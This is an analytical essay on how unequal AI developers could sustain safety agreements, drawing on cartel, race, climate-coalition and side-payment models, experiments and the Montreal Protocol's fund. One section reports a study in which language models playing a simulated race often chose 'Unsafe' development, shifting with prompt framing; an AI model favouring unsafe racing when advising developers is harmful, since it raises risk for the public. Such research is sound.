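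For example, suppose two firms sell the same product and customers will pay up to 10 for it. Firm A can make a unit for 4 and firm B for 6. While they collude, both charge 10 and each serves half the market. If collusion ends, A charges just under 6, takes every customer and earns almost 2 per unit, while B earns nothing. B keeps to the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.5, but A does so only if its discount factor is at least 0.75. If A gets 60% of the market instead, both firms keep to the agreement at a discount factor of 0.6 or more, and no other division of the market gives a lower shared threshold. If both firms had the same costs, that threshold would be 0.5.

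A is the weak member here because its costs are low, whereas C was the weak member of the safety agreement because its costs were high. Each had the least to lose if cooperation ended. A developer's bargaining position therefore depends on both its compliance costs and how well it would do without an agreement.

Differences in patience have a similar effect. *Collusion Among Asymmetric Firms* (Harrington, 1989) studies firms with equal costs but different discount factors. Suppose a firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one period and earns nothing afterwards. It complies only if its market share is at least 1 minus its discount factor. Two firms can both meet this condition if their discount factors average at least 1/2. If A's is 0.9 and B's is 0.3, A needs at least 10% of the market and B needs at least 70%. Equal shares would fail, but giving B between 70% and 90%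 would work.

An AI developer may be impatient because it is short of cash or thinks the race is nearly over. Competition law would not let its rivals give it 70% of the customers, but they could perhaps offer it a shorter delay or more time to comply. Patient members would then carry more of the burden.

### Races between unequal rivals

A developer in a race may care mostly about finishing first, whereas cartel models assume that firms want to sell at a high price for as long as possible. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state can improve its performance by giving up some safety. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

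Information about a rival's capabilities can reduce the danger or increase it. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. For example, if a safety practice takes two months, a follower six months behind can't overtake the leader by skipping it, but a follower one month behind can, and the leader knows this.

The result of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that requiring developers to publish how quickly they are advancing could backfire. The leading US companies are closely matched, so they might each see confirmation that they have a real chance of winning by cutting corners. But these companies already learn a lot about one another from released models, so an agreement may add little to what they know.

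Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. A capable follower in a highly hostile rivalry may cut corners. A developer that is a reliable partner while far behind could therefore become unreliable once it gets close to the leader.

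*The IAEA Solution* presents a related model in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, this exchange can prevent a race only if the follower is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even a very large disaster won't restrain rivals if they would all suffer equally. Suppose the winner of the race gets *V* and the loser gets nothing, and a disaster that reduces each developer's payoff by *D* occurs with probability *p* whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is *V* − *pD* and the loser's is −*pD*. The difference is *V*, however large *D* is, so each would still rather be first.

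This argument holds only if the risk of disaster is the same whoever goes first and however the others behave. If a developer's own haste raised that risk by 5 percentage points, racing would lower its expected payoff by a further 0.05*D*, and it would not race if *D* were large enough. A developer that believes its rival is careless, however, has more reason to race, because it may think disaster is less likely if it wins.

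### A race for small prizes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a simple race of this kind. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which advanced it by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. A company earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe if its rival chose Safe, and 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe if its rival chose Unsafe.

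The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race, but the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

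With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each. If one switches to always choosing Unsafe, that player expects 48.6 and the other 5.4. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 27.2. Among these fixed strategies, the race is a stag hunt, because each player does best by matching the other. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does.

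Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group's higher figure is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later and South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

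The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe, as one would expect in a stag hunt.

The evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to play Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice. After a participant had played Unsafe, a larger lead was instead associated with slightly higher odds of playing Unsafe again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely. Everyone started level,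 so a player who was behind had usually played Safe more often than the opponent.

### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models, collecting 60 player histories from each. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of choices for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People played Unsafe 56% of the time, but individual people varied far more than most of the models did.

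The effect of a company's position in the race depended on the model and on how the prompt described the company's executive. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the executive as someone who takes large risks, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

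It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of who is ahead can't respond sensibly to its position.

### Players who start unequal

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) created the inequality themselves in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*. They put 240 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left.

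The experimenters set each player's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, every player paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40 when they could start choosing how much to pay. Both kinds of group still needed €84, or €2 a round from each player. If everyone in an unequal group paid that amount, the poorer players would end with €14 each and the richer ones with €26.

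Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. When players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, seven equal groups and six unequal groups succeeded. In the unequal groups that reached the target, the richer players tended to make up for the earlier difference by paying more. With only ten groups of each kind, the three-group gap without announcements could easily be chance, but it makes sense that unequal groups would do worse. Equal players have an obvious way to share the cost, whereas unequal players first have to agree whether a fair share means equal payments from now on or equal payments overall.

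Experiments like these are most useful for testing a mechanism. They show that people often respond to what others have just done and that visible inequality can make it harder for a group to reach a target everybody wants to reach. But they can't measure how strongly a company would respond. A student with €40 has no investors, lawyers or board, and a participant playing for £2 may gamble for fun. Companies can also negotiate for months and hire people to check on their rivals. In the race experiment, a setback harmed only the company that caused it, so the players never faced the shared danger that safety agreements are meant to reduce.

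The language model results are weaker evidence about how companies behave, since one sentence in the prompt can reverse them. They may matter more as evidence about AI systems themselves if developers let those systems advise on these decisions.

### Rules that protect incumbents

Developers can also respond to unequal costs by trying to write the rules. Suppose an established developer earns 100 if it has no competitor and 60 if a start-up enters the market, and the start-up would earn 10. A safety rule that costs each of them 12 keeps the start-up out, because it would lose 2 by entering. The established developer then earns 88, which is 28 more than it would earn without the rule, even if the rule makes nobody safer.

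Critics accuse the leading AI companies of using safety fears to hold back competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt start-ups. Critics have a further reason for suspicion because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing the planned standards body. Leaving Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments would spare them the expense, but they might later have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

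A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is worthwhile, especially if the company already complies with it. But a rule that benefits its supporters may also reduce risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors, because no competitor had to delay too. It would be more informative to know which costs a company accepts that its smaller rivals don't.

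One answer to the critics is to limit the stricter duties to the largest companies, as California did in 2025 with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework only if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In the example above, a similar threshold would let the start-up enter and earn its 10, while the established developer would still pay 12.

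Established companies may already face more pressure over safety than newcomers. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) models a market in which an unsafe model damages a well-known company's reputation more than a new one's. The newcomer can then concentrate on performance and needs much less data to compete. A common safety standard would remove this advantage, so newcomers might resent a standard that incumbents call fair.

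Size thresholds don't resolve every complaint. They don't help Meta, which is far too large to qualify as a small company and has published the weights of many of its models. They may also exclude dangerous models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

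An exemption also lets a small developer free-ride. This matters little while the developer is far behind, but if it comes within a month or two of the leaders, they have a reason to cut corners or abandon the agreement. A capability threshold would bring the developer into the agreement at about that point, but it would also impose the heaviest duties just when the developer had its best chance of overtaking the leaders.

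## Compensating the members who lose

An exemption keeps a developer in an agreement by reducing its obligations. The other members can instead compensate the developer, with money or some other benefit, for following the same rule as everyone else. Economists call this a side payment.

In the three-developer example, C gets 1 by staying and 8 by leaving, so it needs another 7 to stay. Its membership raises A's and B's payoffs from 2 to 6 each, a gain of 4. If A and B each pay C 3.5, C receives the 7 it needs, and A and B are each still 0.5 better off than if C left.

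| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three adopt, no payment | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| C leaves, A and B continue | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| All three adopt, A and B pay 3.5 each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 13 |

A and B are better off than they would be without C, and C does exactly as well as it would by leaving. If A and B each paid 3.6, C would have a clear reason to stay.

### When the total is large enough

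This calculation assumes transferable utility, which means that value passes between parties one for one, so the 3.5 that A gives up is worth 3.5 to C. According to Kornek and colleagues, this requires that all payoffs be in a common unit, such as dollars, and that an extra dollar be worth the same to a party however many it already has. Money comes closer to meeting these conditions than chips or staff, which can lose value when they change hands.

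With transferable utility, a simple test shows whether payments could hold a group together. Let *u*ᵢ(*S*) be party *i*'s payoff when group *S* has an agreement, and *u*ᵢ(*S* − *i*) its payoff if it alone leaves. The group is potentially internally stable if

Σ *u*ᵢ(*S*) ≥ Σ *u*ᵢ(*S* − *i*),

where both sums run over all the members of *S*. In other words, the group's total has to cover what each member could get by leaving. The three developers have 13 between them. A and B would each get 0 by leaving, because the agreement would collapse, and C would get 8. The group needs 8 and passes with 5 to spare.

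C can receive only part of that 5. Because the test covers one exit at a time, A and B could pay as much as 6 each and still pass it. But if they had to pay more than 4 each, they would do better to let C leave and continue as a pair. The total payment therefore has to be between 7 and 8. The difference of 1 equals what C's adoption adds to the developers' total.

Payments can't help if every member wants to leave. If adoption cost all three developers 6, each would get 6 by staying and 8 by leaving. Keeping all three in would take 24, but they would have only 18 in total, so any payment that kept one developer in would give another more reason to leave. If C's cost is 11, the total falls to 13, but the amount needed falls much further, from 24 to 8. The other two developers would no longer continue the agreement if A or B left, so A and B each have a lot to lose by leaving and can afford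 to pay C to stay.

Passing the test means some division of the total would keep everyone in, but the parties may not agree on that division. In the climate models that Kornek and colleagues compare, the modellers calculate each country's emissions first and then the payments, which the countries never bargain over.

### What inequality does to climate coalitions

The identical countries in Barrett's model can't buy one another's cooperation, because they all have the same reason to leave a large treaty. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, studied a similar model with two kinds of country. They found that a stable agreement has at most three members, all of the same kind, if there are no payments, and that its size depends on how the countries differ if there are.

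Suppose each unit of pollution costs one exposed country 5 and every other country 1, and cutting pollution by *q* costs a country *q*²/2. If the exposed country and three others form an agreement, each member counts the harm to all four and cuts by 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, at a cost of 32. The table shows what a member would save and lose by leaving, given how the remaining members would adjust their cuts.

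| Member that leaves | Costs it saves | Benefits it loses | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exposed country | 19.5 | 90 | −70.5 |
| One of the other three | 31.5 | 10 | 21.5 |

The three ordinary members need 64.5 in all to stay, and the exposed country can pay up to 70.5, so payments can keep them in the agreement. If pollution harmed the exposed country only four times as much, it could pay up to 43.5, but the others would need 45. Payments become sufficient at about 4.24 times. The working paper's table gives 3.73, but its own cost formulas give the higher figure. A more exposed country can pay more partners to cooperate.

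Differences in the cost of cutting pollution don't have this effect in the model. However large they are, payments can sustain only an agreement between two countries, one of each kind. A member that can cut cheaply has to cut the most and has a strong reason to leave. Its partners value its cuts no more than identical countries would, so they have no extra gain from which to pay it to stay.

This finding qualifies the three-developer example, in which a difference in costs was enough for compensation to work. Each developer had to adopt the practice fully or not at all, so the agreement ended if A or B left. In the climate model, when one country leaves, the others cut emissions a little less. AI developers could often make similar adjustments by testing less thoroughly or shortening a delay. In that case, the most promising payers are developers that value the others' safety work unusually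 highly, perhaps because they fear a disaster more or would lose more customers after one.

Simulations suggest that the gains from compensation could be large. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 unequal countries. Each member of a coalition received what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever remained, set by a formula based on benefits and costs. In the case McGinty highlights, stable coalitions closed 47% of the gap in emissions between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% when the countries were identical. They achieved 72% of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 9% for identical countries.

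Inequality can also enlarge a coalition without payments, but this achieves little. *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw, 2012) models countries that differ in both what they gain from emissions and how much pollution harms them. Large coalitions can be stable, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and these countries contribute hardly anything. Without payments, a small coalition of the countries whose participation matters always does better. An AI agreement could similarly attract many signatories whose models were never likely to be dangerous.

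Models of real-world regions give different results for how many countries payments can persuade to join a climate treaty. *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements* reports that well-designed payments may persuade almost all countries to sign, whereas payments in the WITCH model could not.

How a group divides its gains also matters. The Shapley value, for example, pays each party according to its average contribution to the groups it could join. *Asymmetry optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* found that this and other familiar formulas don't meet the conditions for a payment scheme that reliably supports the best possible stable coalition. An equal division has the same weakness among the three developers. It would give C 4.33, which is more than enough to keep C in if its exit would end the agreement, but too little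 if A and B would continue without it.

### Subsidies from outside

If a group's total is too small to keep every subgroup from leaving, an outsider may be able to make up the difference. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made only if everyone stays, that makes the core nonempty. The core is nonempty when the total, including the payment, can be divided so that no subgroup would do better on its own.

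The three developers that want to share a testing facility need 12 to satisfy every pair but can save only 10. The cost of stability is therefore 2, and a subsidy of that size lets each developer get 4.

The subsidy can be large compared with what the group achieves. Suppose nine equal developers could build a facility worth 1, but any six of them could build it without the others. Each group of six must receive at least 1 to stay, so each developer needs 1/6 and all nine need 1.5. The outsider has to add 0.5, half the facility's value. Bachrach and colleagues prove that when separate groups never lose by combining, the subsidy needed, called the cost of stability, is at most √*n* − 1 times what all *n* parties earn together. For 16 developers, that limit is three times their joint earnings.

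Their definition suits projects that benefit only the participants. A safety practice also benefits developers that don't adopt it, so an outsider would need to help cover what each developer could gain by free-riding. When adoption costs each of three developers 6, the group is 6 short of the 24 it needs to match those gains. The developers could not raise that 6 themselves, but a government could justify paying it if it expected the third developer's adoption to spare the public harm worth 20.

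Some countries might pay in the same way without joining a climate treaty. Ansink and Withagen call them supporters and show that, under mild conditions, some countries would choose this role. The supporters' money makes membership more attractive, so the coalition grows. This benefits the supporters, the original members, the countries that join and those that continue to free-ride.

### The Multilateral Fund

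Governments have used compensation to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1987, China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals. Industrial countries had caused most of the damage, and the two governments wanted help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

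Industrial countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, and they agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries had to end almost all use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it originally targeted. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

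The fund wasn't solely responsible for the protocol's success. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out, so a country that refused the money would still have faced a penalty. Compensation was also cheap, because industry found affordable substitutes. By comparison, *Side payments*, a simulation of climate clubs started by one or two large emitters, puts the necessary payments at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The cost of compensating an AI developer would depend on what the agreement required. Paying for an auditor would be closer to the cost of replacing a refrigerant, while compensating a developer for losing its lead could cost as much as the lead is worth.

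### Sharing the winner's profits

AI developers could also arrange compensation before they know who will need it. Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. Such a promise has a low expected cost when a developer makes it, because any one company is unlikely to earn profits that large.

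Whether sharing the winner's gains slows a race depends on who receives the money. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. By cutting corners on safety, a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but it also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost it 200. Cutting corners brings it 20 on average and costs it 10, so it has a reason to cut them. If the winner has to give 30 to the loser, winning is worth only 40 more than losing, and cutting corners brings 8, which is less than the 10 it costs. If the winner gives the 30 to the public instead, the difference is 70, and cutting corners brings 14, so it is still worthwhile. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely, so their version is closer to paying the public.

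The promise also has to last until keeping it becomes expensive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had reached it.

Developers that own shares in one another have a more direct claim on the winner's profits. In the race above, if each developer owned 30% of the other, the loser would again get 30 and neither would cut corners. Keeping C in the three-developer agreement would take slightly larger stakes. Suppose each developer owns a share *h* of each of the other two, so that its original owners keep 1 − 2*h* of it. C's owners get (1 − 2*h*) × 1 + *h* × 12 if C stays and (1 − 2*h*) × 8 + *h* × 4 if it leaves. They prefer to stay only if *h* is above 7/22, or about 32%, which comes close to merging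 the three companies. Google already owns part of Anthropic, but antitrust authorities would probably object to mutual holdings that large.

### A fee on cooperation

Compensation in chips, data or research could make AI more dangerous. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model of a race in which each developer releases its system once the system's expected value reaches a threshold. If two developers share resources, the expected value of both systems rises and they reach the threshold sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. In the model, the chance that a release is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research progresses. Sharing resources therefore raises the expected damage unless something offsets the lost time.

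Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that would find suitable partners, arrange their contracts and check that they comply. It would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration, which economists call a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, and spend the money on alignment research. The fee is

*r* = λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ.

*D* is the damage from a disaster, *k* is the factor by which the deal raises the developers' values, and μ is the rate at which those values grow. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, τ is two years, μ is 0.5 a year and the deal raises both values by 5%. Each developer then reaches its threshold 0.1 years sooner, and the formula uses the sum, 0.2 years. The fee is 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.2 × *D*, or about 3.7% of the damage.

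Kapelko thinks windfall clauses need an authority to impose them, whereas developers would use the matchmaker voluntarily if its fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko expects a moderate fee to meet both conditions easily for large developers. But the fee rises with the possible damage, reaching about $370 billion for a $10 trillion disaster. Developers would then either abandon the deal, leaving no money for research, or negotiate directly to avoid the fee. They are therefore least likely to use the matchmaker when the possible disaster is largest.

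Partners that met through the matchmaker might also bypass it later. Kapelko would exclude them from future deals. For example, if a developer gains 5 from a deal in each period and pays 1, half of the matchmaker's fee of 2, it saves 1 now by bypassing the matchmaker but loses 4 in every later period. It keeps paying if its discount factor is above 0.2, assuming the matchmaker discovers the bypass and other developers refuse to deal with the offender.

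The money may also speed up the race if research meant to improve safety makes models more capable. Kapelko finds that above a certain rate of this leakage, no number of deals lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage eventually makes expanding the scheme counterproductive. The matchmaker also does little for a member like C, because the fee pays for research that benefits everyone and doesn't compensate the developer with the highest costs.

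### When several members should pay

Each member that benefits from compensation may leave the others to pay for it. A and B can avoid this because C needs money from both. If A stops paying its 3.5, C leaves and A's payoff falls from 2.5 to 2. But suppose four developers each gained 4 from C's membership. Two payments of 3.5 would still be enough to keep C in, so the two developers that paid would gain 0.5 each while the other two would gain 4 each, and all four would prefer to let others pay.

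Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find the same problem among exposed countries. At most two of them can belong to a stable agreement that relies on payments, because with three, each would rather leave and benefit from what the other two pay for. Cooperation is also much harder to secure through payments with two exposed members than with one. An agreement between two exposed countries and two others requires pollution to harm the exposed countries at least 7.87 times as much as the others. For an agreement of ten, the minimum ratio is about 129 with two exposed countries and below 20 with one.

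The Multilateral Fund bases contributions on the scale the United Nations uses for its dues, so donors don't have to renegotiate their shares each time. AI developers could divide the bill by revenue or computing power and make each payment conditional on the others. If one developer refused to pay, the arrangement would then end for everyone, as it does for A and B.

### Inflated costs

C knows its own costs better than A and B do, and it receives more compensation if it exaggerates them. Suppose A and B know only that adoption costs C either 10.5 or 11.5, with equal probability. C then needs either 6.5 or 7.5 to stay. If they offer 7.5, C accepts in either case, and they keep 0.5 of the 8 that its membership is worth to them. If they offer 6.5, C accepts only when its costs are low, so they have an even chance of keeping 1.5, for an expected gain of 0.75. They do better with the lower offer,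 although half the time C leaves an agreement from which all three could have gained.

The Multilateral Fund limits exaggerated claims by paying only for documented extra costs and by capping what it will pay per kilogram of chemicals eliminated. An AI agreement could treat auditors' fees, safety staff and monitoring equipment the same way. Losses from a delayed launch are harder to measure because they consist of sales that never took place. A developer could claim that it lost a major customer because of a six-week delay, and nobody could disprove it.

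### Paying for threats

If compensation is based on what a member could get by leaving, that member also has a reason to make leaving more attractive. Suppose C spends 0.4 preparing to compete without the safety practice, which raises its payoff from leaving from 8 to 8.8. A and B now have to pay C 7.8 instead of 7, and they still gain slightly by paying. C ends up 0.4 better off, but the group as a whole loses the 0.4 that C spent.

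Factories exploited a climate scheme in much this way. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, manufacturers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 could sell credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of the process. Factories could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, and some appear to have produced more of the gas to get paid for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The Multilateral Fund guards against a similar abuse by refusing to pay to convert factories built after July 1995. AI developers could likewise base compensation on a member's position before negotiations began.

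Even without threats, a developer might delay joining because it hopes to be paid. In a climate model by Hoel and Schneider, the prospect of payment weakens countries' incentive to join, and the largest stable agreement is smaller with payments than without them. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge think this result depends on how the model represents social pressure to take part.

The members can make threats too. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study a coalition that can renegotiate its plans and pay outsiders to cooperate. In some versions of their model, the coalition can extort money from outsiders by threatening to punish them. In their public goods example, which rules out extortion, outsiders contribute more than otherwise identical members and end up with less. The coalition also can't commit to rewarding outsiders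 after its next renegotiation, because they will have no say in it. If the coalition renegotiates in every period, an outsider can rely only on money it receives in the same period it does the work.

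## Resources that cannot be handed over freely

Payments can keep C in the agreement only if enough of their value reaches C. That is less certain if A and B give C chips, cloud time or research instead of money, and competition law may forbid any form of payment.

### When there is no total to divide

If value passes freely between parties, a single number, the total a group can earn, describes what the group can achieve, because its members can divide that total however they like. Ray treats this as a special case. In general, each group *S* has a set *V*(*S*) of payoff combinations it can reach, with one payoff for each member. When value can't pass freely (non-transferable utility), the members have to choose from that set. If A and B can reach only (6, 2) and (3, 3), they can't choose (4, 4), even though it has the same total as (6, 2).

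When resources can't be handed over freely, the definition of the core stays the same, but comparing totals no longer shows whether a group could do better by leaving. Suppose developers A, B and C share a testing facility that suits A's models best. It saves A 9 units, and B and C 3 each. Any two of them could build a smaller facility that saves each of them 4. If the developers can pay one another, A gives 2 to each of the others, everyone ends up with 5, and no pair can do better by leaving. If they can't, B and C leave and save 4 each. A schedule for the shared facility that saved each developer 4.5 would keep all three in, although total savings would fall from 15 to 13.5.

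Barriers to payment can also keep a group together. In an earlier example, any pair of developers could save 8 and all three could save 10, so some pair could always do better by leaving. Suppose instead that nobody can transfer these savings and that they fall unevenly within each pair. If A and B pair up, A gets 6 and B gets 2. If B and C pair up, B gets 6 and C gets 2. If C and A pair up, C gets 6 and A gets 2. If all three stay together, each gets 3.33. A would gain by leaving with B, but B would get only 2, and A can't make up the difference. The other pairs face the same obstacle, so everyone stays.

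In 1967, the economist Herbert Scarf proved that the core is nonempty under a general condition. We can think of each developer as having one unit of time to divide among groups, and of a group as operating only while all its members are present. A collection of groups is balanced if the developers can use up all their time in those groups. The three pairs are balanced, because each developer can spend half its time in each of its two pairs. Suppose a list gives a payoff for every developer, and each group in a balanced collection could give its own members their listed payoffs. Scarf's condition is that the full group can provide any such list to everyone at once.

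At the testing facility, each pair can save its members 4 each, so the condition requires the full group to be able to save all three at least 4 each. The schedule that saves them 9, 3 and 3 doesn't meet this requirement, but the one that saves them 4.5 each does. Ray notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary when utility is non-transferable, so a group that fails it may still have a stable agreement.

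### How much has to arrive

A and B each gain 4 from C's membership, so together they will give up at most 8. C needs 7 to stay, so they can keep C in the agreement only if no more than 1 is lost in the transfer.

| Share of the gift's value that reaches C | A and B must give | What A and B keep of their gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 7.37 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 7.78 | 0.22 |
| 87.5% | 8.00 | 0 |
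| 80% | 8.75 | −0.75 |

The agreement fails if less than 7/8 of what A and B give reaches C. C also needed a discount factor of 7/8 to comply without compensation, but the match is a coincidence. If C's adoption were worth 3.75 each to A and B instead of 4, they would give up at most 7.5, so 93% would have to reach C, while the discount factor C needed would still be 7/8.

Adding some money can make a wasteful transfer of computing time workable. If 80% of the value of computing time reaches C, A and B can give 3 in money and 5 in computing time, and C receives 3 + 4 = 7. A and B would have nothing left over, so they would want to give a slightly larger share in money.

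The share can also exceed 100%, because the recipient may value a resource more than the giver does. For example, an hour on chips that A leaves idle at night may be worth 1 to A and 3 to C. Paying C in chip time then costs A less than paying C the same value in money.

### What developers could offer

A company's directors have to justify giving money to a competitor. Holland & Knight list fiduciary duties, which directors owe to the company and its shareholders, among the legal risks of pacing agreements. Even with the money, C may have to wait months for chips if they are scarce.

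Giving C the chips themselves would avoid the wait, but they may not suit its software. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, called TPUs, while many other developers rely mainly on Nvidia's. Engineers have to adapt code written for one kind before it runs well on the other. If A lends C chips for 50 days and C spends the first 7 adapting its code, C gets 43 useful days, or 86% of the loan, which is just too little to keep it in the agreement. With a 100-day loan, it would get 93%. Export controls can also block the transfer. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so an American developer might need a licence to compensate a Chinese one with hardware.

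Cloud time lets C use chips without moving them. But a developer that has promised to buy computing power from only one supplier, as OpenAI had with Microsoft until January 2025, could not accept time on a rival's cloud. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but didn't let Microsoft force the dispute into arbitration. A developer without an exclusive contract might still refuse time on a rival's cloud, because running its code there could expose its methods and its model's weights. Encryption and isolated hardware reduce that risk but don't remove it.

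A could give C the weights of its model at almost no cost and still keep the original. But C could go on using them after leaving the agreement, so they would give it no reason to stay. Sharing the weights would also create another copy that thieves could steal. Access to the model over the internet gives C a better reason to stay, because A can withdraw it.

Data pose similar problems. A developer can't take back a dataset that a rival has already used for training, and it may not be allowed to share the data at all. Customers' conversations are subject to privacy law, and a licence to train on a newspaper's archive may not let the developer pass the articles on.

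Developers can lend staff, but they can't force people to move or stop them from resigning. An engineer on loan may also bring home a rival's secrets. C might value a promise from A not to recruit C's employees, but such a promise would probably be illegal. In 2010 the US Department of Justice made Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies end agreements not to approach one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims.

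A can share safety research, such as a method for detecting deception in models, and still use it, but sharing gives C a reason to stay in the agreement only if C would lose access by leaving. Publishing the method would give C access either way, while restricting it to members would leave other developers' models less safe than they could be. The most useful exchanges may also involve unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in their 2025 pilot exercise, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have feared regulators' attention.

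Time in the lead is the hardest resource to transfer, because its value depends on others not having it. Suppose a developer earns an extra 10 a month while it leads alone, and two developers tied for the lead earn an extra 2 each. If A is ahead and waits for C to catch up, A gives up 8 a month and C gains 2, so C gets only a quarter of what A gives up.

OpenAI has nevertheless made a promise of this kind. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say who would estimate the chance, so a rival could hardly rely on the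 promise. Felstead adds that keeping it might break antitrust law, because the other developer would presumably have to agree to the help.

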